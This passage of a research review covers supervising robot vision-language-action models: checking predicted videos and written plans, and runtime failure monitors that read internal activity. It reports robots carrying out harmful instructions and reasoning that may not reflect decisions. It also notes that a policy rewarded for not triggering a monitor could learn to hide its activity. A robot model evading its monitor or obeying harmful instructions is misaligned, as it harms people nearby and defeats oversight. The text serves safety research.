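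The prediction may also matter more at some moments than at others. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Use Imagination*, ran 500 trials of five long tasks on a real robot. When they stopped the movement part of the model from reading the predicted future, a larger share of the failures occurred while the robot was searching for an object or approaching it. When they disturbed different parts of the prediction, the middle and distant parts mattered more during the approach, and the near part mattered more during grasping and placing. Reliance on the prediction during the approach would suit a supervisor, because there is still time to stop the arm before it reaches the object. However, the first result shows only the stage at which failures occurred, not how much the prediction helped overall.

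### Comparing the prediction with what happens

*GreenWAM* (Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted camera images with the real ones on 50 simulated tasks. In 19 of the 20 failures reviewed in familiar scenes, the model had correctly predicted the outcome, including the mistake. The predicted images showed, for instance, a block that the gripper never released, or blocks stacked in the wrong order. A supervisor who knew the task could have objected before the robot moved, but would have had little warning, because the model predicts only one chunk of movements at a time.

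The predictions were less reliable in scenes with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights. Of 20 failures there, 13 came from errors in perceiving the changed scene. In some of these the prediction didn't match what happened, and in others the robot grasped the wrong object, as predicted. The robot succeeded in 85% of the episodes with the most accurate predictions and 27% of those with the least accurate. Episodes with accurate predictions in the first 100 steps succeeded twice as often as those with poor ones. *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) describes a monitor that uses mismatches between predictions and what happens to decide when the robot should plan again.

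A prediction is most dangerous when it shows success but the robot is about to fail. In one example from *EVO-WAM* (2026), a robot had to put a stapler on a weighing scale. The predicted video showed the stapler on the scale, but when the researchers ran the accompanying movements in a simulator, the gripper failed to pick up the stapler. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar error in a model that receives the robot's movements and predicts their result. The model predicted that the robot would grasp a piece of fruit, but the real robot missed it. A plausible video doesn't establish that a model captures the effects of the robot's actions, as *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out.

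Such errors probably arise partly because most training demonstrations end in success, so a video generator learns to produce successful endings. In *Achieve What You Imagined*, Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that their model could often generate a video of the completed task before it could reliably produce the movements to complete it. They therefore treat the video as a goal. A second model predicts what the movements would lead to, and training adjusts only the movement part to bring that prediction closer to the video and the final image closer to the task's goal. On four real tasks, this raised the average success rate from 43.4% to 75.1%. A supervisor should probably also treat such a video as a goal, at least until the robot has shown that it can reach it.

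An engineer can also check whether the video and the movements agree. In the stapler example, a separate network inferred from the video what the robot would have to do, and this differed from the proposed movements, which revealed the error. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) reports that agreement between predicted movements and predicted changes separates successful from failed runs on many tasks. But *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026), which uses a similar score, cautions that agreement within the model does not show that the predictions will match reality. If a robot misjudges the height of a table, its video and its movements may agree and both be wrong.

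### Plans in words

A written plan is easier to correct than a video. DeepThinkVLA, a vision-language-action model with 2.9 billion parameters, writes a short description of the scene and its next step, outputs ten actions, and repeats. For the task "turn on the stove", its plan gives the locations of the stove and its knob and ends with an instruction to turn the knob. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) changed the objects named in the instruction, the plan or both, and ran 600 simulated episodes of each combination.

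| Instruction | Written plan | Success on the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The robot's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | The robot's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | The plan for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows show that the plan influences the movements. The robot received the same wrong instruction in both, and restoring the correct plan raised success by 47.8 points. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that success would be within 5 to 15 points of normal, but the gap was 38 points. They also cite an earlier experiment by Zawalski and colleagues in which people corrected another robot's written plan and raised success on its hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

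The second row is less encouraging. A supervisor who read a plan naming the wrong object would have expected the robot to fail, yet it did what the instruction asked about three quarters of the time. Most of the substituted objects weren't in the scene, which may have made the plan easier to ignore. In the other three LIBERO suites, where the robot relies less on language to know its goal, wrong plans lowered the success rate by only 3 to 6 points. Models also differ in whether they follow the plan or the instruction. Trinh and colleagues cite a test that gave another policy, GraspVLA, mismatched plans and instructions. It completed the task in the plan 94.2% of the time and never the one in the instruction.

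Written reasoning can also improve a robot's performance without showing how the robot reached its decision. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning "functional" if it improves performance and "faithful" if it shows how the model reached its decision. They examined 200 responses from NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models before and after reinforcement learning. The predicted trajectory often improved even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

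Suppose a driving model outputs the explanation that it is changing lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road. If the explanation is faithful, the car should stay in its lane when an engineer edits the tree out of the image. Foutter and colleagues trained a model to generate reasoning that fits the scene, is coherent and matches the manoeuvre, and it was 1.6 times as responsive to unusual edited scenes as an existing model. They acknowledge that such consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it, since a network could choose the lane change directly from the image and generate a matching explanation.

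*Do What You Say* (2025) describes the opposite problem, in which the written plan is often right but the robot doesn't reliably follow it. Language models may also stop writing down their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Futures that nobody can look at

Predicted images are also becoming less common while robots are operating. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) notes that several recent world action models stop generating them after training to save time. Fast-WAM, for example, learns to predict video but outputs only movements when it controls a robot.

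Other models keep a prediction but compress it. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents LAWA, which predicts a short sequence of learned codes for the changes that should happen next. LAWA took 42.9% less time per block of movements than a matched model that predicted images. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, it succeeded 80.8% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the model with images and 76.3% for the researchers' own version of Fast-WAM. If results like these hold up, engineers will have little reason to keep the images except to let people see what the model predicts.

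*Foresight Without Seeing* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ForeWAM, a system that chooses a robot's movements without generating an image of the future. Its video network makes one pass over the current image and some "future" slots filled with random noise. The network that chooses the movements then takes the internal activity at those slots as input. ForeWAM responds in 88.7 milliseconds, against 556.3 for Fast-WAM. Fast-WAM doesn't generate images when running either, so the speedup probably comes mostly from ForeWAM's smaller movement network, which has one layer instead of 30. To find out what the slots contain, a supervisor would have to train a decoder and run the usual checks on it.

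In *AWM-VLA*, Lanji, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to make compressed predictions readable. Their model predicts a list of numbers for each object in the future scene, which they present as a short statement such as "cup moves onto plate". A program could check such statements against a list of forbidden outcomes more easily than it could check a video. The predictions add about 2% overhead to running the robot.

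The evidence that these predictions are useful to a supervisor is weak. Human raters preferred the model's explanations in 83.1% of cases, compared with 62.4% for an earlier method that predicts the scene as a whole. But a policy with no predictions scored 41.2%, so it isn't clear what the raters were comparing. People may also prefer an explanation that is wrong. The robot succeeded more often when its training included object predictions, but that doesn't show that it uses them to choose its movements. The paper also credits OpenVLA to the wrong researchers, which is a reason to be cautious about its other claims.

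LAWA may offer another way to get a picture back. Its designers trained the codes alongside a network that reconstructs the next camera image from the current one and a code. An engineer could run that network separately and show the result to a supervisor. LAWA's movement network reads the codes, so this picture would come from something the robot can act on, unlike a picture from the video branch, which the movement network never reads and the designers drop after training. The reconstructed picture might still be too blurry to distinguish the two cans.

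## Monitoring robots from their internal activity

A person can't inspect decoded plans and predicted images for every robot in a warehouse. A runtime monitor automates the job. At each step, it computes a score from the robot's internal activity, and if the score exceeds a threshold, it stops the robot or calls a person. Nearly all the monitors built so far check for signs that the robot is failing at its task.

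### From activity to an alarm

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju et al., 2025) describes a monitor for VLAs. A small neural network reads the activity of the VLA's last layer, just before the VLA turns it into movements, and outputs the score. This small network is trained on successful and failed runs, labeled only by their outcome. One version scores each step separately and keeps a running total, and the other is recurrent. Both take less than a millisecond per step.

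To set the threshold, they recorded how the score changes during successful runs that the monitor had not trained on. They then chose a threshold $\delta_t$ for each step $t$, somewhat above the average score at that step, so that

$$P(s_t > \delta_t \text{ at any step} \mid \text{the run succeeds}) \le \alpha,$$

where $s_t$ is the score and $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate that the operator will accept. This method, conformal prediction, guarantees the rate only if new runs resemble the runs that set the threshold. Gu and colleagues also applied thresholds from familiar tasks to new ones, where the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

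The rate also has to apply to whole runs. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) instead set a threshold that the score should exceed at 5% of steps in undisturbed runs. Because a run has many steps, the best probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run.

### What a 5% false alarm rate means

Suppose a warehouse robot makes 1,000 deliveries and 2% of them fail. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate raises 49 false alarms during the 980 successful runs. If it catches 64% of the 20 failures, as one of the monitors below did at a 5% false alarm rate, it also raises about 13 correct alarms, so about four in five of its alarms are false. Even if it caught all 20 failures, about 71% of its alarms would be false. For half of the alarms to be correct at the 64% catch rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.3%.

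This problem tends not to show up in published tests because failures are common in them, often about half the runs. Some tests also allow many more false alarms. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages its results over thresholds that allow alarms in 15, 20 and 25% of successful runs. At 20%, the warehouse would get 196 false alarms. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the robot pause and look again, but probably not if a person has to walk over each time.

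### Recognising failure on new tasks

Researchers often compare monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across four pairings of a VLA with a simulated benchmark, the version of SAFE that adds up its scores averaged 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on unseen ones. The best alternative on unseen tasks, which measured how close the activity was to stored examples of success and failure, reached 0.74. Gu and colleagues also tested a real arm on 13 tasks, three of them unseen, and SAFE again did best.

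The score can fall much further on a new task than it does in those averages. Park and colleagues tested SAFE on π0.5 as it controlled a real robot arm handling cubes. SAFE's balanced accuracy, which weights failed and successful runs equally, was 99.2% on familiar tasks and 79.7% on unseen ones.

Park and colleagues think SAFE's labels are part of the problem. A robot may pick up a carrot correctly and then miss the bowl, but SAFE's training treats the good grasp as part of the failure. Their monitor learns from the same run-level labels, but its training compares only the highest-scoring step of a failed run with that of a successful one. A second training term pushes scores after the sharpest rise above those before it. This raised balanced accuracy to 91.4% on the unseen cube tasks, and from SAFE's 87.8% to 97.2% on unseen kitchen tasks. In simulation with π0.5, accuracy on unseen tasks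 rose from 64.1% to 71.3%, which is still not very good.

Engineers may have few recorded failures to learn from. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, need none. They fit a linear decoder to π0.5's activity during successful runs to estimate what fraction of the task remains. The monitor compares this estimate, $\hat\zeta_t$, with the fraction that should remain after $t$ steps if successful runs last $\mu$ steps on average:

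$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right).$$

If a task normally takes 200 steps, half of it should remain at step 100, so the expected reading is 0.5. If the robot has dropped the spoon, the reading might be 0.8 instead, and the score is the difference, 0.3.

The monitor's AUROC was 0.909 on six simulated tasks, and 0.900 when the decoder was trained on three of them and tested on the other three. But the score also depends on elapsed time. If the robot gets stuck and the decoder's reading stays at 0.8, the score keeps rising. A simple timer would catch some of the same failures, and Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't compare their monitor with one.

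They also tested six tasks on a real robot arm, this time scoring how well the monitor separated moments after a failure began from normal ones. They report averages of 0.78 for familiar tasks and 0.81 for unseen ones. However, their six scores for familiar tasks average 0.72, and an older monitor that also reads internal activity averages slightly more, 0.76, when calculated the same way. The score for pouring coffee beans was 0.26, which is worse than guessing. These figures are rough because each task had only 20 runs.

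### Naming what went wrong

The person who answers an alarm can't tell from a single score what to fix. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) build the alarm from named sparse autoencoder features. They give a feature a name such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next" only if the description is true at least 90% of the time the feature is strongly active, both in the original runs and in separate ones. Earlier work found that most VLA features are memorised sequences, which they argue may come from averaging the activity over all tokens first.

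The monitor tracks how long each named feature has been active and how often it switches on and off. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, the monitor can report that the robot decided to close its gripper too early, whereas someone watching the arm would see only a missed grasp.

In simulation with π0.5, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.991 and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs, compared with 0.988 and 6% for a monitor that used the full activity. With OpenVLA, its AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00. The test included a task that no part of the method had trained on, but the scores combine it with familiar tasks. With a third policy, LingBot-VLA, the AUROC was only 0.58 on one task and 0.72 on another. In one of those two tasks, most failures happened after the part of the run that the monitor evaluated.

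The explanations are less reliable than the alarms. They were right about the type of failure in only 15 of 48 failed OpenVLA runs. On a real robot, the main version of the monitor scored 0.70 on a stove task and 0.60 on stacking cups. Neither score was clearly better than chance. The operator stopped failing runs after about two seconds, which left the monitor little to detect.

Yang and Mokalla looked for failure signals in π0.5's action generator on LIBERO tasks. The best signal was the confidence of a probe that reads the direction of movement. Attention patterns also helped predict failure, while a probe for the gripper's state was less useful. Comparison with probes fitted to random labels indicated that the confidence of an arbitrary probe would not work as well. But they summarised each run as a whole, so their results don't show whether the signal appears in time to stop the robot.

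### How early the alarm comes

Most of these alarms come during a failure or after it. In the published examples from SAFE's real robot, the alarm sounds after the robot has frozen or the object has slipped from its gripper. With π0.5 in simulation, Ahmed and colleagues' monitor, which reads named features, raised the alarm a median of 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for a monitor that reads the full activity. They also tested a rule based only on elapsed time, which raised the alarm once a run had outlasted 95% of successful ones. That rule was 49 to 158 steps late, compared with 10 to 28 for the named features.

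At a 5% false alarm rate, the progress monitor caught none of the failures by a quarter of the way through the run, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. In the same test, SAFE's recurrent version caught 37% by halfway and 72% by the end.

A late alarm can still be useful. In one of SAFE's examples, OpenVLA misses its grasp but continues with the placing movement, much like the robot described at the start, which heads for the sink without the cup. An alarm at that point can prevent a wasted movement, but if the robot has already dropped a glass on the floor, the alarm comes too late to prevent the damage.

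Mahato and Ren looked for signs of failure in the 15 steps before it happened. When a black rectangle covered part of OpenVLA's camera image, a linear probe identified those steps with an AUROC of 0.972. A measure of how much small changes to the image altered the robot's actions scored 0.496. But the test runs started from the same object positions as the runs used to fit the probe, so the probe may have learned what those particular runs look like. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the probe's score fell to 0.689.

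### Monitors that don't read the network

A monitor can also work from the robot's movements or camera images. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a dissertation by Agia (2026), describes one called Sentinel, first published in 2024. At each decision, Sentinel samples many possible blocks of movements and checks whether they agree with the previous ones where they overlap in time. A robot that keeps switching which side of an obstacle to pass gets a high inconsistency score. This check can miss a robot that consistently does the wrong thing, so a vision-language model separately reviews the video and judges whether the task is progressing.

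On a real robot pushing a chair, the action check and the video model together caught all 10 failures, after 9.6 seconds on average, with one false alarm in 10 successful runs. The action check is much faster than the video model, which took 14 seconds on average to respond. But when robots failed consistently in simulation, the action check caught only 44% of failures, and adding the video model raised this to 93%. Agia states that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them.

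In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to predict failures before they happen. One part of their monitor learns from successful and failed runs to recognise trouble in the current camera image. The other part forecasts how risky the scene will be after the robot's planned movements, without generating an image. Its forecasts were clearly less accurate when it was given movements from a different run, so it does use the planned movements.

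ReAP had higher balanced accuracy than SAFE in three of four simulated settings and about the same in the fourth. With OpenVLA, it scored 77% to SAFE's 69%, and its alarms came on average a third of the way through failed runs, compared with almost two thirds for SAFE. It also did better on all three real tasks, though only slightly on stacking plates.

Liu and colleagues trained a simple detector on features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network unrelated to the robot. On a measure that combines accuracy with early warning, it scored 0.635, slightly above the 0.622 for SAFE, which reads the robot's internal activity. As with decoding position, a monitor that reads internal activity may be picking up information that is already available in the image. *ActProbe* (2026) argues that internal features mix the appearance of the scene with the robot's behaviour and so transfer poorly to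 other tasks. It adds that outsiders can't read a closed model's internal activity.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found a clearer advantage for internal activity on new tasks. They compared their monitor with SAFE, with Sentinel's action check, with part of a system called FIPER that measures how uncertain the robot's actions are, and with FAIL-Detect, which flags activity or images unlike those in successful runs. These are the AUROCs for whole simulated runs:

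| Monitor | Reads | Trained on all six tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | Internal activity | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| SAFE | Internal activity | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| FAIL-Detect | Internal activity | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| FAIL-Detect, camera version | Camera images | 0.881 | 0.667 |
| FIPER, action part | Actions | 0.793 | 0.843 |
| Sentinel, action part | Actions | 0.477 | 0.482 |

Reading internal activity is evidently not enough to detect failures on new tasks, since FAIL-Detect reads it and still did poorly on them. FAIL-Detect flags anything unfamiliar as a possible failure, and a new task is unfamiliar even when the robot succeeds. The camera version has the same limitation, so a camera monitor trained on failures, as ReAP was, might do better than the table suggests.

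Bhardwaj and colleagues also fitted a progress probe to PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0.5 was built from. This probe reached 0.88, compared with 0.93 for the probe on π0.5. Robot training therefore added some signal, but most of it was available without that training.

Monitoring internal activity is most likely to help when the mistake is in the network, for example when it selects the action of closing the gripper before it represents the bowl as within reach. It is unlikely to help when coffee beans spill during a normal pouring movement. It also requires little extra computation, because the robot has already computed the activity. An engineer could reasonably run a camera monitor and an internal one together, provided they set the false alarm rate for the two combined.

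### Succeeding at the wrong task

All these monitors judge how well a run is going by the robot's task. Some are trained on failures and others on successes, but none is trained to recognize successes that a supervisor would forbid. If a robot's task is to hand a knife to a toddler and it does so with steady movements and a firm grasp, a perfect failure monitor should raise no alarm.

In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) come closest to testing this case. They added a harmful reason, such as making a dog sick, to five ordinary kitchen tasks, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl. They implied the reason, stated it as fact or announced it bluntly. π0.5 completed 95 to 97% of the harmful requests, about the same as with harmless reasons. OpenVLA-OFT completed none, but it also failed whenever the added reason was harmless, because it couldn't handle the extra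 sentence.

Filters that read the instruction flagged 92 to 98% of the blunt requests but at most 6% of the implied ones, though people recognised the harm in 82% of the implied requests. A linear probe on π0.5's internal activity flagged only 12 to 16% of harmful requests, depending on how openly the requests stated the harm.

Here the harmful purpose belongs to the person giving the instruction. The robot may represent only the task of putting cheese in a bowl, in which case its internal activity contains no harmful intention. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a real robot. It refused 2 of 100 harmful instructions and carried out 60, including 17 of 20 to stab a baby doll. The paper's remedy is to ask the model, before the first movement, whether it would carry out the instruction, a check that also doesn't read internal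 activity.

We searched for a test of an internal monitor on a robot that competently pursues a wrong or harmful goal of its own, but found none. A first test could use a mild example, such as the robots described earlier that went for the familiar object instead of the requested one.

### What a monitor of intentions would need

Engineers would first need labelled cases. Ordinary recordings contain few robots with known bad goals, so engineers would have to create examples, for instance by training copies of a policy in simulation to fetch the medicine bottle whatever the instruction. They would also need runs in which a robot fetches the same bottle because someone properly asked for it. Otherwise the monitor may learn only to recognise the bottle. Such shortcuts are easy to learn. For example, a classifier that only counted words could separate Karne and Balaji's harmful instructions from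 the harmless ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97. The final test should use forbidden goals that were absent from training.

Engineers would then have to change the activity that the monitor reads and see whether the robot changes its goal. Ahmed and colleagues ran a test of this kind on individual movements. In OpenVLA, forcing a feature named for a direction to stay active moved the arm in that direction for 12 of 14 movements. In π0.5, the feature for one direction predicted the movement well, but strengthening it moved the arm the opposite way, so an engineer who used it to correct the robot would have made things worse.

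The warning also has to come early enough to act on. Suppose an arm moving at half a metre per second is 30 centimetres from someone's hand, or 0.6 seconds from contact. If the monitor waits for three high readings at ten per second and the arm takes 0.2 seconds to stop, only 0.1 seconds are left. Waiting for more readings would reduce false alarms from goals that the robot considers and drops, like the routes that rats replay but don't take, but there isn't time for that here. The monitor would have to detect the goal near the start of the reach.

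Finally, the monitor has to keep working when engineers retrain the policy. Karne and Balaji fitted new probes to PaliGemma and to π0.5, and the AUROC in π0.5 was 0.20 lower for implied harm and 0.03 lower for blunt requests. Refitting a probe may therefore not be enough if training has made the information harder to read, although the information could remain in a form that a linear probe misses. After each update, engineers would need to retest the monitor on the labelled cases and repeat the intervention test. They should also avoid rewarding the policy for not setting off the monitor, since that could teach it to change the activity the monitor reads while keeping the behaviour.
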